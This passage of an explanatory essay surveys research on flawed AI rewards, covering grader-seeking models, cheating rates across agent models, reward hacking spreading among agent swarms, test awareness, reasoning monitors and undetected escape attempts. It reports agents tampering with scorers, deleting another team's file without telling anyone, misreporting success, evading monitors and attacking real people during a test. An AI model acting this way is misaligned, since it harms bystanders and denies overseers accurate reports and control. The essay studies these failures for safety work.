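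More variety in training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less likely as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that a modest change was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in later tests.

The clinic could have the same problem. Suppose its booking agent earns a point for each patient who gets enough time, which is a much better reward than counting patients. If everyone in the training records who needed 45 minutes was over 70, the agent may learn to give long appointments to older patients. A developer could find this problem by looking for features that always occur together in the records, but not by inspecting the reward.

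### Agents that pursue the grader's approval

During training, the grader can reward the intended behavior as reliably as the coin marked the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that pursues the goals its developers intended act the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader.

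They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run:

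| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. In 14 other coding evaluations, mostly about harmless style choices, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on average, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between users and company leaders and didn't mention a grader, behavior changed much less over the run.

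These versions came from a capabilities-only run with no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. But some of the models' outputs stated their priorities openly. In one example Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, and a late version gave an even one because a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

For a reward-seeking agent, the optimum is a good guide to behavior as long as the reviewer examines the grader the agent believes it faces. If the agent is wrong about what the grader checks, or believes that nobody is grading it, the optimum of the real reward is a much weaker guide.

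Adding variety to training may not solve this problem, although it did in CoinRun. An agent that correctly guesses what each new grader will reward gets full reward, so training does not correct it.

### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

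| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

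Every model faced the same scenarios, so a check based only on the task must give the same result for all of them. Such a check can show that deleting the other team's file would free up space and pass, but not that one model will cheat almost 80 times as often as another. Loopholes are worth closing even for the model that cheated least, because at its rate of 0.8%, an agent that handled 10,000 such tasks would cheat about 80 times.

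How often a given model cheats also depends on its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under increasingly strict rules. Listing the forbidden behaviors and warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

Whether an agent cheats depends even more on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A developer who tests one agent at a time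 could therefore get a reassuring result and then see much more cheating once agents share their work.

### Watching an agent that suspects a test

If the task alone can't predict an agent's behavior, a trial run can help only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards, and many models now suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

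A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

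*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark, where the task had an unintended exploitable flaw.

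A difference of this size would greatly weaken the evidence from a trial. Suppose a reviewer thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest or to cheat on 34% of tasks, and then watches 20 trial runs without seeing any cheating. If a cheating agent behaves the same way in trials, the probability that this agent is a cheat falls to about 1 in 4,000. If a cheating agent recognizes the trial and cheats only 7% of the time, the probability is still

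0.93²⁰ / (1 + 0.93²⁰) ≈ 0.19

Models can behave better or worse when they treat a scenario as a test or as artificial. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a game.

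Bad behavior in a test matters even if the model thought the situation was unreal, and it deserves more weight than a clean trial. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

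Developers can also study agents in real use, where there is no test to recognize, but this finds problems only after the agents are already working for users. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 such coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

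Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use a second model to read it for signs of cheating. A flawed reward can make that reasoning less useful for detecting cheating, even if nobody trains the model to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it.

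When trained with the correct rewards, the models did what the flawed reward favored in 5% of cases on average. This rose to 87% when they were trained with the flawed rewards, and the monitor flagged only 18% of those cases. Models wrote answers up to three times too long, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within the length limit. The prompt still described the intended task, and the reasoning followed the prompt.

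The flawed rewards were cruder than most real ones. The coding reward, for instance, went only to programs that failed at least one test. Still, the result is a problem for anyone hoping to catch a bad objective by reading an agent's reasoning, because the bad objective made the reasoning less informative.

In Yan and Hewitt's remedy, a language model uses examples of high- and low-scoring behavior from training to generate descriptions of what the reward might favor. The system then adds the best description to the prompt during training. This raised their two measures of how useful the reasoning was to a monitor by 24 and 42 points out of 100. One model's reasoning then contained an explicit statement that it needed to produce a buggy solution. A developer could also use the descriptions to check the reward, but only after some training has produced the behavior they are based on.

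Some models can also solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra did so on mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for earlier models.

Monitoring actions alone can also miss escapes. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated environment, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

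### Why a bad optimum is still worth repairing

Repairing an objective with a bad optimum is worthwhile even if agents often don't do what the optimum predicts, mainly because training pushes behavior toward higher reward. The reweighting rule and Pan and colleagues' experiments both show this. If the clinic's agent still books some long appointments under a reward that counts only patients, the next version may stop booking them.

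Leaving a fault in place can also affect behavior on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid tested the effect of what agents had seen, not what they had learned in training, but the cheating also spread beyond the original loophole.

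Some faults in an objective are less urgent than others, because an agent gets no reward from a loophole it never tries, and some absurd optima may need abilities that no agent will have for years. A developer with limited time could start with the loopholes that the strongest available model can already exploit when told to, even if the agent in training has never used them.
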